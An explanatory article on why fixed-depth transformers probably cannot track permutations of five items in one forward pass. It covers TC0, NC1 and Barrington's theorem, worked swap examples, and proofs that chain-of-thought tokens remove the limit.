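# Permutation tracking in transformers: the limit of a single pass and the cost of chain of thought

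## The swap problem and how a transformer reads it

Permutation tracking is the task of finding the final order of a fixed set of items from a starting order and a list of rearrangements. It is a small, exact case of state tracking, which means working out something's current state from a list of changes to it. Computer scientists give language models this task because the rules are simple, a few lines of code can check the answer, and the list can be any length. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, uses the same number of processing layers to produce each piece of output, however long the input is. Those layers are enough for short lists of swaps, but probably not for lists of unlimited length unless the model is allowed to write down intermediate results.

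### Eight swaps on five items

Five items start in the order ABCDE. A swap such as (1 2) exchanges whichever items are in positions 1 and 2 at that moment. For example, the third swap below, (1 5), exchanges B and E because B has moved to position 1 by then.

| Step | Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 2) | BACDE |
| 2 | (2 3) | BCADE |
| 3 | (1 5) | ECADB |
| 4 | (3 4) | ECDAB |
| 5 | (2 5) | EBDAC |
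| 6 | (1 3) | DBEAC |
| 7 | (4 5) | DBECA |
| 8 | (2 4) | DCEBA |

The answer is DCEBA. Each order follows from the one above it and a single swap, so a person working by hand needs to keep only the latest order. Reversing the first two swaps, so that (2 3) comes before (1 2), gives CABDE after two steps instead of BCADE, so a tally of which swaps occurred is not enough to determine the answer.

A permutation is any rearrangement of a fixed set of items, and a swap is a permutation that exchanges the items in two positions and leaves the rest alone. Composing permutations means doing one after another, and the result is also a permutation. For example, (1 2) followed by (2 3) is the single permutation that turns ABCDE into BCADE. The running product after k steps is the composition of the first k permutations in the list. The right-hand column of the table shows each running product as the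 order it produces from ABCDE.

Five items have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations, which form the set S5. Half of them, the 60 that take an even number of swaps, form the smaller set A5. The permutation that leads to DCEBA belongs to A5 because it took eight swaps, though four well-chosen swaps would also produce it. The word problem is to find the single permutation that results from doing a given list of permutations in order. Algebraists call such a list a "word". Limiting the list to swaps makes little difference, because any permutation of five items breaks up into at most four swaps, so n arbitrary permutations become at most 4n swaps.

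The number five also matters. The permutations of four or fewer items form a group that can be built from commutative pieces, in which order makes no difference. Such a group is called solvable. S5 and A5 are not solvable, and A5 is the smallest non-solvable group.

### What the toy stands for

Permutation tracking matters because of a theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that the theorem lets one convert many other tracking tasks, such as evaluating true-or-false expressions and simulating any machine with a finite number of internal states, into permutation tracking on five or more objects. The conversion rewrites an input of the other task as a list of permutations whose product reveals the answer. A device that solved the word problem for S5 at every length could therefore solve all of those tasks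 once their inputs were rewritten.

Some familiar tasks contain the S5 word problem. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give three examples: a Python program that swaps entries of a list, a story in which Alice and Carl trade coins, and a game of chess. For chess, they place a black rook and four black queens side by side on the back rank and translate each permutation into a fixed sequence of moves that rearranges the five pieces accordingly. Finding the rook's final position then solves an instance of the word problem. The construction relies on a notation that records only the source and target squares of each move, so a reader has to know which piece stood on the source square. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, uses the same format. Standard notation names the piece, which Merrill and colleagues acknowledge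 may make tracking easier.

Computer code also shows how much easier most tracking is. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts changes to variables into four levels:

- A program sets x to 4 and never changes it.
- A program overwrites x with a new value, so that only the latest assignment counts.
- A program updates x from its own old value, as when it adds 3.
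- A program exchanges x and y, and the value of each now depends on the history of both.

Only the last level reaches the difficulty of S5. A story that moves Anna from room to room belongs to the second level, since Anna is in the last room it mentions. The benchmark's premise is that the simpler levels may matter more in practice. This is a fair caution about results on S5, which represents the hardest kind of tracking with finitely many states. A model that fails on S5 may still follow an ordinary narrative well. At every level, the individual changes are easy to understand. A language model usually reads a single event correctly, as *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) observes, but has trouble combining the events.

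### One pass through the layers

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose for simplicity that each swap is one token. The model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then go up through a stack of layers. In the standard design, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, set out formally, each layer has two parts:

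1. Attention moves information between positions. Position i computes a score for itself and for every earlier position, converts the scores into weights w that add up to 1, and collects the weighted sum w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wᵢvᵢ, where each v is a vector that the model derives from the layer below.
2. A small feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, without looking at the others.

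After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one token. A forward pass is the run from the input through all the layers to that one next token.

All eight swaps enter the first layer at the same time. The vector above the fifth swap, (2 5), can draw on the four swaps before it, but the order they produce, ECDAB, on which the fifth swap acts, has not been computed yet. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) pictures the model as a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Information travels right and up, never down. If the model computes each order from the one before, BCADE has to sit in a higher layer than BACDE, and ECADB in a higher one still. At one swap per layer, a model with four layers gets only as far as ECDAB, with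 four swaps left to apply.

Attention can look at all the swaps at once, and for some tasks one layer is enough to combine its inputs. With a light switch and a list of flips, for example, only the number of flips matters, and a weighted sum can count them well. Composing swaps is not a sum, because the order matters. The same two swaps produce BCADE in one order and CABDE in the other, so a model that knows the position of each swap must still work out what the sequence does. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), attention cannot combine a series of updates in a way that fully respects their order, and applying them one at a time takes a number of layers that grows with the list.

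Lengthening the input does not help, because the number of layers stays the same. Each layer has a hundred times as many vectors to compute for a list of 800 swaps as for a list of eight, but the model computes them side by side. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer computation as wider and no deeper. Depth grows only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input.

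Whenever a language model writes more than one token, it appends each new token to the text and runs another forward pass, in which that token enters at the bottom layer. A result that had reached the top layer is then available to the first. A chain of thought is a series of such tokens that the model generates before its answer and then reads back. In the example, the model could write BACDE, then BCADE, and so on down the table. If each order were a single token, every pass would only have to find the latest order and the next swap, and combine them. Generating T tokens takes T successive passes, so the number of steps that can build on one another is no longer limited by the number of layers. A separate proof shows that written steps of this kind remove the limit.

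### Depth, size and two classes of circuits

To prove that a transformer is not deep enough for a problem, researchers compare it with a Boolean circuit, which is a network of gates without loops, with bits as inputs and outputs. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, which is also the time the circuit needs if all gates at the same level work simultaneously. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a solution to a problem is a family of circuits, one for each length n. Researchers study how size and depth grow with n.

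TC0 is the class of problems that such families solve with constant depth and polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n. The gates may have any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Computing the majority of n bits is the simplest example of a problem in TC0. A single gate outputs 1 for 1011010, which has four ones among seven bits, and a million bits also need only one gate, with a million inputs, so the depth is 1 in both cases.

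NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with polynomial size and a depth that grows as the logarithm of n. For example, a balanced tree of seven AND gates can check whether eight bits are all 1. Four gates combine the bits in pairs, two combine the four results, and one combines the last two, so the depth is 3. For 1,024 bits, the depth is 10. No circuit of two-input gates can do this with less depth, because an output after d levels depends on at most 2^d inputs.

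The same tree can solve the word problem for S5. The swaps must stay in order but can be grouped in any way, so neighbouring swaps can be merged before the result of the earlier ones is known. In the example, the first four swaps turn ABCDE into ECDAB. The last four, taken alone, turn ABCDE into CBAED, which means they take the third item, then the second, first, fifth and fourth. Doing the same to ECDAB gives DCEBA, as before. Each half splits into pairs in the same way, so eight swaps need three rounds of merging and a million need twenty. Each merge has only 120 × 120 possible inputs, so a small circuit of fixed depth can handle it.

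Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, since a tree of two-input gates can compute the majority function. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, the word problem for S5 is one of those problems.

### The exact claim

If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, a transformer with a fixed number of layers, fixed weights and log precision cannot return the correct final order in a single forward pass for every list of permutations of five items, at every length. Log precision means that the number of bits used to store each number is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. This gives a vector enough room to point to any position in the input, but too little to hold a whole long list. The precision assumption comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022). Merrill and Sabharwal also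 note that their theorem does not cover a model that conditions on its own earlier output, so the claim here is limited to a single pass.

The theorem is about one fixed model given lists of swaps that grow without limit. It guarantees only that the model errs on at least one list at infinitely many lengths, and it does not give the length at which the errors begin. For any given length, it does not rule out a transformer that tracks every list up to that length correctly. Five positions allow ten different swaps, so there are 10^8 lists of eight swaps, and a large enough model could in principle store the answer to each.

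A fixed model can handle much longer lists of swaps by merging them in rounds than by applying one swap per layer. For a class of problems that includes this one, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 32 layers suffice for inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for up to 440,000. Each doubling of the length takes four more layers. Suitable weights therefore exist at these depths, but training may not find them. In an experiment from *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a two-layer transformer trained on lists of 1 to 16 permutations of five items learned to solve lists of up to six. On lists of twelve or more, it did no better than chance, even with eight times the training budget.

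## The proof that one pass is not enough

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that TC0 circuits can compute anything a fixed-depth, log-precision transformer computes in one forward pass. Barrington showed that the word problem for S5 is as hard as any problem in NC1. A transformer that solved the word problem at every length in one pass would therefore put all of NC1 in TC0, making the two classes equal.

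### From layers to gates

A forward pass consists of arithmetic, so the first task is to replace each arithmetic operation with a group of gates whose depth stays constant as the input grows. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the known constructions. In each layer, the model multiplies the vector at position j by three fixed matrices to get a query qⱼ, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. Three formulas then give the scores, the weights for the sum of the values, and the output of the feedforward network:

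- The score of position j for position i is sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d, where d is the number of entries in a key.
- The weight wᵢⱼ is exp(sᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(sᵢₘ) over all positions m up to i.
- The feedforward network turns a vector y into W₂·max(0, W₁y + b₁) + b₂, where the matrices W and the vectors b are fixed.

Most of these operations take only a few numbers as input, and log precision keeps the numbers short. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and each number has ten bits. Two numbers then have 2^20 possible combinations, about a million, so a circuit can contain the complete multiplication table. For each row of the table, an AND gate tests whether the inputs match that row, and OR gates pass on the answer from the row that matches. The circuit's depth does not depend on the number of rows. In general, a table for two numbers of c·log₂ n bits has n^(2c) rows, which is polynomial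 in n. Exponentials, division and the maximum in the feedforward network can be computed from tables in the same way.

The sums over all positions need a different method, because a table for n numbers at once would have exponentially many rows. Majority gates can compute these sums by counting. Constant inputs shift a majority gate's threshold. For example, a gate with seven real inputs and four constant zeros outputs 1 only if at least six of the seven are 1. A circuit can therefore have one gate that checks for at least one 1, another that checks for at least two, and so on. For the input 1011010, the gates for one to four output 1 and the gates for five to seven output 0, so the count is four. To add n numbers, the circuit lines them up in binary and counts the 1s in every column at the same time. A fixed number of further levels then adds the column totals.

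According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, this averaging of n numbers is the step that requires majority gates. Some theoretical models use a simpler attention that copies the vector from the single best-scoring position. These models stay within AC0, the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can solve with only AND, OR and NOT gates.

Each layer becomes a circuit of some constant depth k, so L layers have depth kL. A longer input adds gates side by side, including those for up to n² scores per layer, without adding depth, and the total number of gates stays polynomial. TC0 is close to the best possible bound, because Li, Liu and colleagues proved that constant-depth transformers with log precision can compute everything in TC0 if the length of their vectors can grow polynomially with the input length.

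### Barrington's commutator

Barrington's 1989 theorem converts any logarithmic-depth circuit of two-input gates into a list of permutations of five items. The core of the proof is a way to compute AND by permuting those items.

The construction uses 5-cycles, which are permutations that move all five items around a single loop. Let a be the 5-cycle (1 2 3 4 5), which moves the item in position 1 to position 2, the item in position 2 to position 3, and so on, and the item in position 5 back to position 1. It turns ABCDE into EABCD. Let b be (1 3 5 4 2), which moves the item in position 1 to position 3, the item in position 3 to position 5, and so on, turning ABCDE into BDAEC.

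Now take two input bits, x and y, and follow four instructions starting from ABCDE:

| Instruction | x = 1, y = 1 | x = 1, y = 0 | x = 0, y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If x = 1, do a | EABCD | EABCD | ABCDE |
| If y = 1, do b | ACEDB | EABCD | BDAEC |
| If x = 1, undo a | CEDBA | ABCDE | BDAEC |
| If y = 1, undo b | DCAEB | ABCDE | ABCDE |

If both bits are 0, nothing moves. The items therefore return to their starting order unless x and y are both 1. If both are 1, the items end as DCAEB, the result of another 5-cycle, (1 3 2 5 4). Algebraists call the product "a, then b, then undo a, then undo b" a commutator. If a and b gave the same result in either order, the commutator would do nothing and the trick would fail.

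Because the result is again a 5-cycle, the construction can be repeated. (x AND y) AND (z AND w) can be computed by replacing a with the four-step list for x AND y, and b with the four-step list for z AND w. Renumbering the positions throughout a list can turn the 5-cycle it produces into any other, so each list can produce the 5-cycle that the next level needs. Running a list backwards, with every permutation inverted, undoes it. The new list contains four four-step lists, for a total of 16 steps.

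NOT is simpler. If a list produces the 5-cycle c when a statement is true and leaves the items in place when it is false, adding "undo c" at the end makes the list leave the items in place when the statement is true and produce a 5-cycle when it is false. The extra permutation can be merged into the last step, so the list doesn't get longer. OR follows from AND and NOT, since x OR y is false only when x and y are both false.

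Each level of AND or OR gates multiplies the list's length by four, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of at most 4^d permutations. If the depth is c·log₂ n, the list has at most n^(2c) permutations, which is polynomial in n. For example, the AND of 1,024 bits has a circuit of depth 10 and becomes a list of 4^10 = 1,024² = 1,048,576 permutations. This is a wasteful way to compute AND, but the same method works for every problem in NC1.

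The conversion takes almost no computation. Allender, Pochuev and colleagues (2026), in *Topology inside NC^1*, describe each instruction as an input bit with two permutations, one to use if the bit is 0 and one if it is 1. The difficulty of the original problem lies in composing the resulting list of permutations. The merging tree for S5 shows that the word problem is in NC1. Because every other problem in NC1 also converts to it, computer scientists call it NC1-complete.

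### Lists made only of swaps

Lists made only of swaps are just as hard as Barrington's lists, which contain 5-cycles. Every permutation in Barrington's construction is either a 5-cycle or the permutation that leaves everything in place. These all belong to A5, so the word problem for A5 is also NC1-complete.

Every member of A5 is also a product of exactly four swaps. A 5-cycle takes four. For example, applying (4 5), (3 4), (2 3) and (1 2) in that order turns ABCDE into EABCD, as the permutation a does. The other members take two swaps, except the permutation that leaves everything in place, which takes none. Adding (1 2) twice or four times, respectively, brings the total to four without changing the result.

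Each permutation has to be replaced by exactly four swaps so that a constant-depth circuit can do the replacement. The swaps for the k-th permutation then always fill places 4k − 3 to 4k in the new list, and the circuit does not have to work out how many places the earlier ones took. A method that could track lists of swaps of any length could therefore solve every problem in NC1.

### The contradiction

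Suppose a fixed-depth, log-precision transformer returned the correct final order for every list of swaps. A constant-depth circuit could then solve any problem in NC1, such as deciding whether a long true-or-false expression is true. The circuit would use the input bits to write down Barrington's list, replace each permutation with four swaps, pass the list through the transformer's own circuit, and check whether the final order is ABCDE. Each stage has constant depth and polynomial size, so the whole circuit does too. Every problem in NC1 would therefore be in TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer exists.

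The argument does not depend on the model's training or weights. It also holds for a different model at each input length, with vectors that grow polynomially with that length, as long as the number of layers stays the same. That version requires the stronger form of the conjecture, which covers circuit families with no efficient method for building the circuit for each length. A single model with fixed weights requires only the weaker form.

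### Why five items

With three or four items, repeatedly taking commutators eventually leaves only the permutation that moves nothing. Groups with this property are called solvable. The commutators of permutations of four items all lie among the 12 even permutations. Commutators of those 12 lie in a set of four, made up of the permutation that moves nothing and the three that swap two separate pairs, such as (1 2)(3 4). These four commute, so any commutator built from them leaves every item in place. Barrington's AND therefore gives the same result for true and false after three levels of nesting with four items, and after two levels with three items. A5 is not solvable, because commutators of its members generate all 60 of its permutations again.

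A solvable group also offers a shortcut, which is easiest to see with three items. If the items sit at the corners of a triangle, every rearrangement is a rotation by some number of corners, possibly combined with a flip. A flip reverses the direction of every later rotation. The result of a long list can therefore be found in two rounds of counting. The first round counts the flips before each rotation and gives the rotation a plus sign if the count is even or a minus sign if it is odd. The second round adds the signed rotations, discards multiples of three, and checks whether the total number of flips is odd. These two rounds are enough for a list of any length, and majority gates can do the counting. Four items need one more stage of the same kind.

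Allender and colleagues report that word problems for solvable groups lie in the circuit class ACC0, which allows AND gates, OR gates and gates that count modulo a fixed number. ACC0 is contained in TC0, and the permutations of four items form a solvable group, so the circuit argument puts no limit on a transformer tracking four items through a list of any length. A clock with 120 hours has as many states as S5, but a single sum modulo 120 gives its final hour after any list of moves. The jump from 24 permutations to 120 therefore does not explain why five items are different.

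### Bounds without a conjecture

A transformer can compute less if its numbers have a fixed count of bits, however long the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that such a model stays within AC0, even if its vectors grow polynomially with the input length. AC0 is too weak for permutation tracking because it cannot compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

Permutations can encode the parity of a string of bits. Each 1 becomes the swap (1 2), and each 0 becomes the permutation that does nothing. The final order is BACDE if the number of ones is odd and ABCDE if it is even. If only swaps are allowed, each 1 becomes (1 2) followed by (3 4), and each 0 becomes (1 2) twice. An odd number of ones then gives BADCE.

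A constant-depth circuit of AND and OR gates needs more than polynomially many gates to compute the parity of n bits. At depth d, the required number grows at least as fast as 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) for some constant c > 0. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (Li and Zhong, 2026) traces this bound to work by Johan Håstad in 1989. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof of a bound of this form.

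The constant-precision limit needs no unproved assumption, but it also applies to much easier tasks. Finding the final state of a light switch after a list of flips is a parity problem, and a constant-precision transformer fails at it once the list is long enough. Part of the reason is that such a model cannot spread its attention evenly over a growing input. With eight binary places, a weight of 1/1,000 rounds to zero. A log-precision transformer can count, so it can track the switch but, if the conjecture holds, not the five items. Only this conditional result explains why S5 is harder than ordinary counting.

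In 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved another unconditional bound, for transformers with several layers. The model must apply L functions in sequence, each given in the input as a long table. To do this with L layers, a model in which each position can attend only to earlier ones needs vectors whose size grows as a power of the input length. The result confirms that depth matters, but the functions act on a set that grows with the input, so the theorem does not apply to permutations of five items. A similar bound for models in which every position can attend to every other would be much harder to prove. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits, which would be a breakthrough.

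### Failure on typical lists

The basic theorem is consistent with a model that is wrong on only one list in a billion. For A5, a randomization argument shows that errors must be frequent.

Take any list of permutations g₁, g₂, …, gₙ from A5, and choose random members r₁, r₂, …, rₙ of the same group. Replace g₁ with "g₁, then r₁", g₂ with "undo r₁, then g₂, then r₂", and so on. Each new entry after the first undoes the previous random permutation, so only rₙ is left at the end, and the new list gives the old answer followed by rₙ. Taken by itself, the new list is uniformly random, whatever the old one was.

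Suppose a shallow circuit were correct on 90% of random lists. It would then have a 90% chance of solving any particular list after this disguise. A larger circuit could run many copies in parallel on different disguises of the same list, undo the rₙ in each answer, and take a majority vote. It would still have constant depth and would be correct on every list. If TC0 and NC1 differ in the stronger sense, no such circuit exists, so no shallow circuit can maintain 90% accuracy as the lists grow.

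Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola's 2013 result is much stronger. Under the same kind of assumption, a shallow circuit can do essentially no better on random lists from A5 than guess at random among the 60 possible answers. Later work by He and colleagues builds on this result and calls such a task maximally serial. By their definition, for every power k, a shallow circuit's accuracy exceeds 1/60 by at most n^(−k) once the list length n is large enough. How large n must be depends on the circuit's depth and size, so the result doesn't give a length at which a particular model drops to chance.

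For random lists of permutations from S5, a shallow circuit can guess the final permutation correctly at least twice as often as a blind guess among the 120 orders. It can count the odd permutations in the list to determine whether the final permutation is even or odd (its parity), which leaves 60 candidates. If the list contains only swaps, its length alone determines the parity.

### Where TC0 versus NC1 stands

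No proof or refutation of TC0 ≠ NC1 had appeared by early December 2026. Researchers know little about what constant-depth circuits with majority gates cannot do. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 might contain every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Allender and colleagues write that nobody knows whether even certain ACC0 circuits, which have no majority gates, can solve every problem solvable in exponential time.

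Progress on threshold gates, which generalize majority gates by letting inputs have different weights, gives a sense of how much remains to be proved. For about a decade, the best lower bounds for circuits with just two levels of these gates stayed below n² gates. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) raised the bound to almost n^2.5 in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*. Known bounds weaken quickly as levels are added. For parity, the best lower bound on the number of wires at depth d is about n^(1 + 1/2.41^d), which is only about n^1.00015 at depth 10.

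To show that the S5 word problem lies outside TC0, it would be enough to prove that it needs at least n^1.03 wires at every constant depth. If constant-depth circuits with n³ wires could solve the problem, we could cut the list into blocks of length n^0.01, solve each block with a small copy of the circuit, and repeat the process on the list of results. After a hundred rounds, a single permutation would remain. The new circuit would have a hundred times the original depth, which is still constant, but only about n^1.02 wires. The same method compresses a circuit of any polynomial size, so the n^1.03 bound would rule them all out. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký published this kind of argument in 2010, but nobody has yet proved the bound.

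AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026, and one of the results sounds similar to this one. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a machine-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP. The theorem means that algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers, cannot compute the permanent, a certain sum of products of matrix entries, if they are limited to polynomial size. In the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains why this does not separate classes of Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits. Algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones. For example, a fast randomized algorithm can tell whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, while the corresponding question is NP-complete even for Boolean circuits with two levels. The new lower bound for matrix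 multiplication is also restricted to algebraic circuits, as William Gasarch notes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

The AI results closest to the question of whether TC0 equals NC1 concern AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates. OpenAI found a function that needs more gates at depth three than Håstad's bound gives. Chukhin then proved a stronger bound for every constant depth from three upward, and Li and Zhong strengthened it again. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the company's October release, lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science, but none of their titles is about TC0 and NC1. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave the question open, because TC0 and NC1 both lie inside P and could be equal whether or not P equals NP.

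In the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles. The refutation is a reason to be careful with conjectures that most experts believe. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after it, then raising it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. The belief that TC0 and NC1 differ rests on decades of failed attempts to find shallow circuits for problems like S5. Those failures are real evidence, but AI systems have recently found algorithms that people had missed for decades.

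### If the two classes were equal

If TC0 equaled NC1, the proof that one pass is not enough would no longer hold. Some family of constant-depth circuits would solve the S5 word problem, and the same depth would suffice for every problem in NC1, because Barrington's conversion adds no levels of gates. Every true-or-false expression, however deeply nested, would have an equivalent circuit of polynomial size with a fixed number of levels.

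Even then, it would not follow that a transformer could track swaps at every length. The result of Li, Liu and colleagues would provide a transformer with a fixed number of layers, but its vectors might have to grow with the input. It would still be unclear whether a single model with vectors of fixed size could do it, or whether training could find the right weights. The parity bound for constant precision would still hold.

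### Eight swaps in three rounds

If the conjecture is true, the number of layers has to grow with the list, but it can grow very slowly. The merging tree for S5, which computer scientists call an associative scan, handles the eight swaps from the example in three rounds:

| Round | Blocks of swaps | What each block does to ABCDE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | BCADE, EBDCA, CEADB, AECBD |
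| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | ECDAB, CBAED |
| 3 | 1–8 | DCEBA |

The method in the table and working through the list from left to right both take seven merges. From left to right, each merge after the first needs the result of the one before, whereas the four merges in round 1 of the table can happen at the same time.

Attention can follow this pattern even though each position receives information only from earlier ones. In each round, a position merges its block of swaps with the block that ends just before its own begins. The eighth position covers swaps 7 and 8 after one round, 5 to 8 after two, and 1 to 8 after three. The other positions compute their running products in the same way. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers can do this for sequences of any length n if their depth grows as log n. Every round performs the same operation, so a model could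 reuse the same layers each time.

Logarithmic growth is enough, but nobody has proved that it is necessary. Circuits with gates of unlimited fan-in can merge blocks of about log n permutations at once by checking every possible sequence of intermediate orders in parallel. That cuts the number of rounds to roughly log n / log log n.

The phrase "inherently serial", from the title of the paper by Li, Liu and colleagues, therefore overstates how serial this problem is. He and colleagues, following that paper, use it to mean that no family of shallow circuits solves every instance, which is true of S5 if TC0 and NC1 differ. But in ordinary language the phrase suggests that each step must wait for the one before, which is false for swaps, since twenty rounds are enough for a million of them. The phrase better fits the problem of evaluating an arbitrary Boolean circuit of polynomial size. Nobody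 knows how to do that in a logarithmic number of rounds, and most complexity theorists believe it is impossible.

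## The proof that written steps are enough, and how many are needed

A two-layer transformer can follow a list of swaps of any length if it writes down the current order after each swap, which makes the chain of thought as long as the list. A chain that grows only as the logarithm of the list's length does not help. Whether lengths in between are enough is still partly open.

### Two layers and a lookup table

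The eight swaps from the example go in positions 1 to 8, and the starting order ABCDE goes in position 9 as a single token. Every forward pass produces its output at the last position, and the token there is always the latest order. The model therefore only has to find the next swap and apply it.

The model can find the next swap by counting. If the text contains k orders, including ABCDE, the model has applied k − 1 swaps and swap k is next. In the first layer, the last position attends equally to all n + k positions. Orders make up k/(n + k) of them, and position 1 makes up 1/(n + k). The transformer's normalization step can rescale this pair to length 1, which gives the unit vector in the direction (k, 1). At swap j, the model counts the swaps up to that position in the same way and gets the unit vector in the direction (j, 1). In the second layer, the dot product of the two vectors is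 1 if j equals k and less than 1 otherwise, so swap k gets the highest score. This matching method comes from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

The feedforward network then looks up the new order. It has one unit for each of the 1,200 combinations of the 120 orders and 10 swaps. Each unit computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a is 1 if the current order matches the unit's order and b is 1 if the current swap matches its swap. Only the unit that matches both outputs 1, and its outgoing weights select the token for the new order.

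In the first pass on the example, the text contains one order, ABCDE, so attention fetches the first swap, (1 2). The table applies it to get BACDE, which the model writes at position 10. In the fifth pass, the text contains five orders, the last of which is ECDAB, so the model fetches (2 5) and writes EBDAC. In the eighth pass, it applies (2 4) to DBECA and writes DCEBA. Each pass applies only one swap, so a list of a million swaps needs more passes but no more layers.

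The construction uses an idealized form of attention that gives all the weight to the highest score and splits it equally among ties. Ordinary attention can come close if the model multiplies the scores by a large enough number, but that number has to grow as the list gets longer, because the dot product for swap k's neighbour falls short of 1 by only about 1/(2k⁴), which is 5 × 10⁻¹³ when k is 1,000. Log precision provides enough bits to represent such a gap, though training may not find weights that use it. For a single known length n, one layer is enough, because the position information at place n + k can contain the number k.

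### One gate per token

The same idea works for any computation that a circuit can do. Li, Liu and colleagues proved that a constant-depth transformer can simulate a circuit of T gates by writing roughly T tokens, each the output of one gate. The position information at each place gives the next gate's type and the two earlier positions that supply its inputs. Attention fetches the two values, and the feedforward network computes the gate's output.

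To evaluate a circuit for "y and not x", with x = 0 in position 1 and y = 1 in position 2, the model first writes NOT x, which is 1, in position 3. It then fetches positions 2 and 3 and writes their AND, which is also 1. The second gate depends on the first gate's output, but the model computes both with the same layers, one gate per pass.

A circuit that tracks five items needs gates in proportion to the number of swaps, so a chain of thought of that length is enough. The same is true for every task that a finite-state machine can do. The model needs only constant precision, although a constant-precision model without a chain fails at the light switch. The dimension of its vectors has to grow as log n for the model to tell all the positions apart.

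The theorem allows a different transformer for each input length, with the circuit stored in the position information. It therefore establishes what a chain of a given length can compute, but it is a weak guide to what one trained model will do on inputs of every length.

### The price of running an ordinary program

Programmers write programs as instructions rather than logic gates. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any program relied on simulating Turing machines, which store data on a tape and move along it one cell at a time. Reaching a distant memory address takes a step for every cell along the way, so a program of t instructions can take about t² tokens.

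*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this overhead by simulating the Word RAM, the standard model for analyzing running times in algorithms textbooks. A Word RAM instruction can read or write any memory address in one step. The transformer's chain of thought is a log of memory updates, each giving an address and its new value. To read an address, the transformer attends to the most recent update for it, so it doesn't have to move along a tape to reach it.

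Simulating t instructions on w-bit memory words takes on the order of t·w tokens if the program has no multiplication or division, and t·w² if it does. The word size grows as the logarithm of the sum of the input length and the running time. For a million instructions and 20-bit words, ignoring constant factors, the simulation takes 20 million or 400 million tokens instead of a trillion. A general simulation that writes down each result needs at least about t·w tokens, because writing a w-bit word in a fixed alphabet takes about w tokens. The proof for ordinary chains of tokens uses a form of attention that selects a single position, and vectors whose size grows as the square of the logarithm.

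With five items this overhead disappears, since one token can hold the whole order. With 1,000 items, writing out the full order would take 1,000 names per swap. A log of updates records only the two positions that changed and their new contents, about 40 bits per swap, plus one full listing at the end.

### What each length of chain adds

Merrill and Sabharwal compared chains whose lengths grow at different rates. They showed that a transformer with a logarithmic number of tokens can solve only problems in L, the class that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n. If standard conjectures hold, this excludes problems such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a directed graph. A linear number of tokens adds more power. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that transformers with polynomially many tokens solve exactly the problems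 in P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The bound for logarithmic chains does not settle whether they can track five items, because the S5 word problem is in L. A program can solve it by storing the current order and a pointer into the list. Li, Liu and colleagues settled the question with a sharper argument, which shows that logarithmic chains remain in TC0.

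| Tokens before the answer | What a fixed-depth, log-precision transformer can solve | Can it track five items at every length? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| About log n | Only problems in TC0 | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| About n | At least every finite-state task | Yes |
| A power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Yes |

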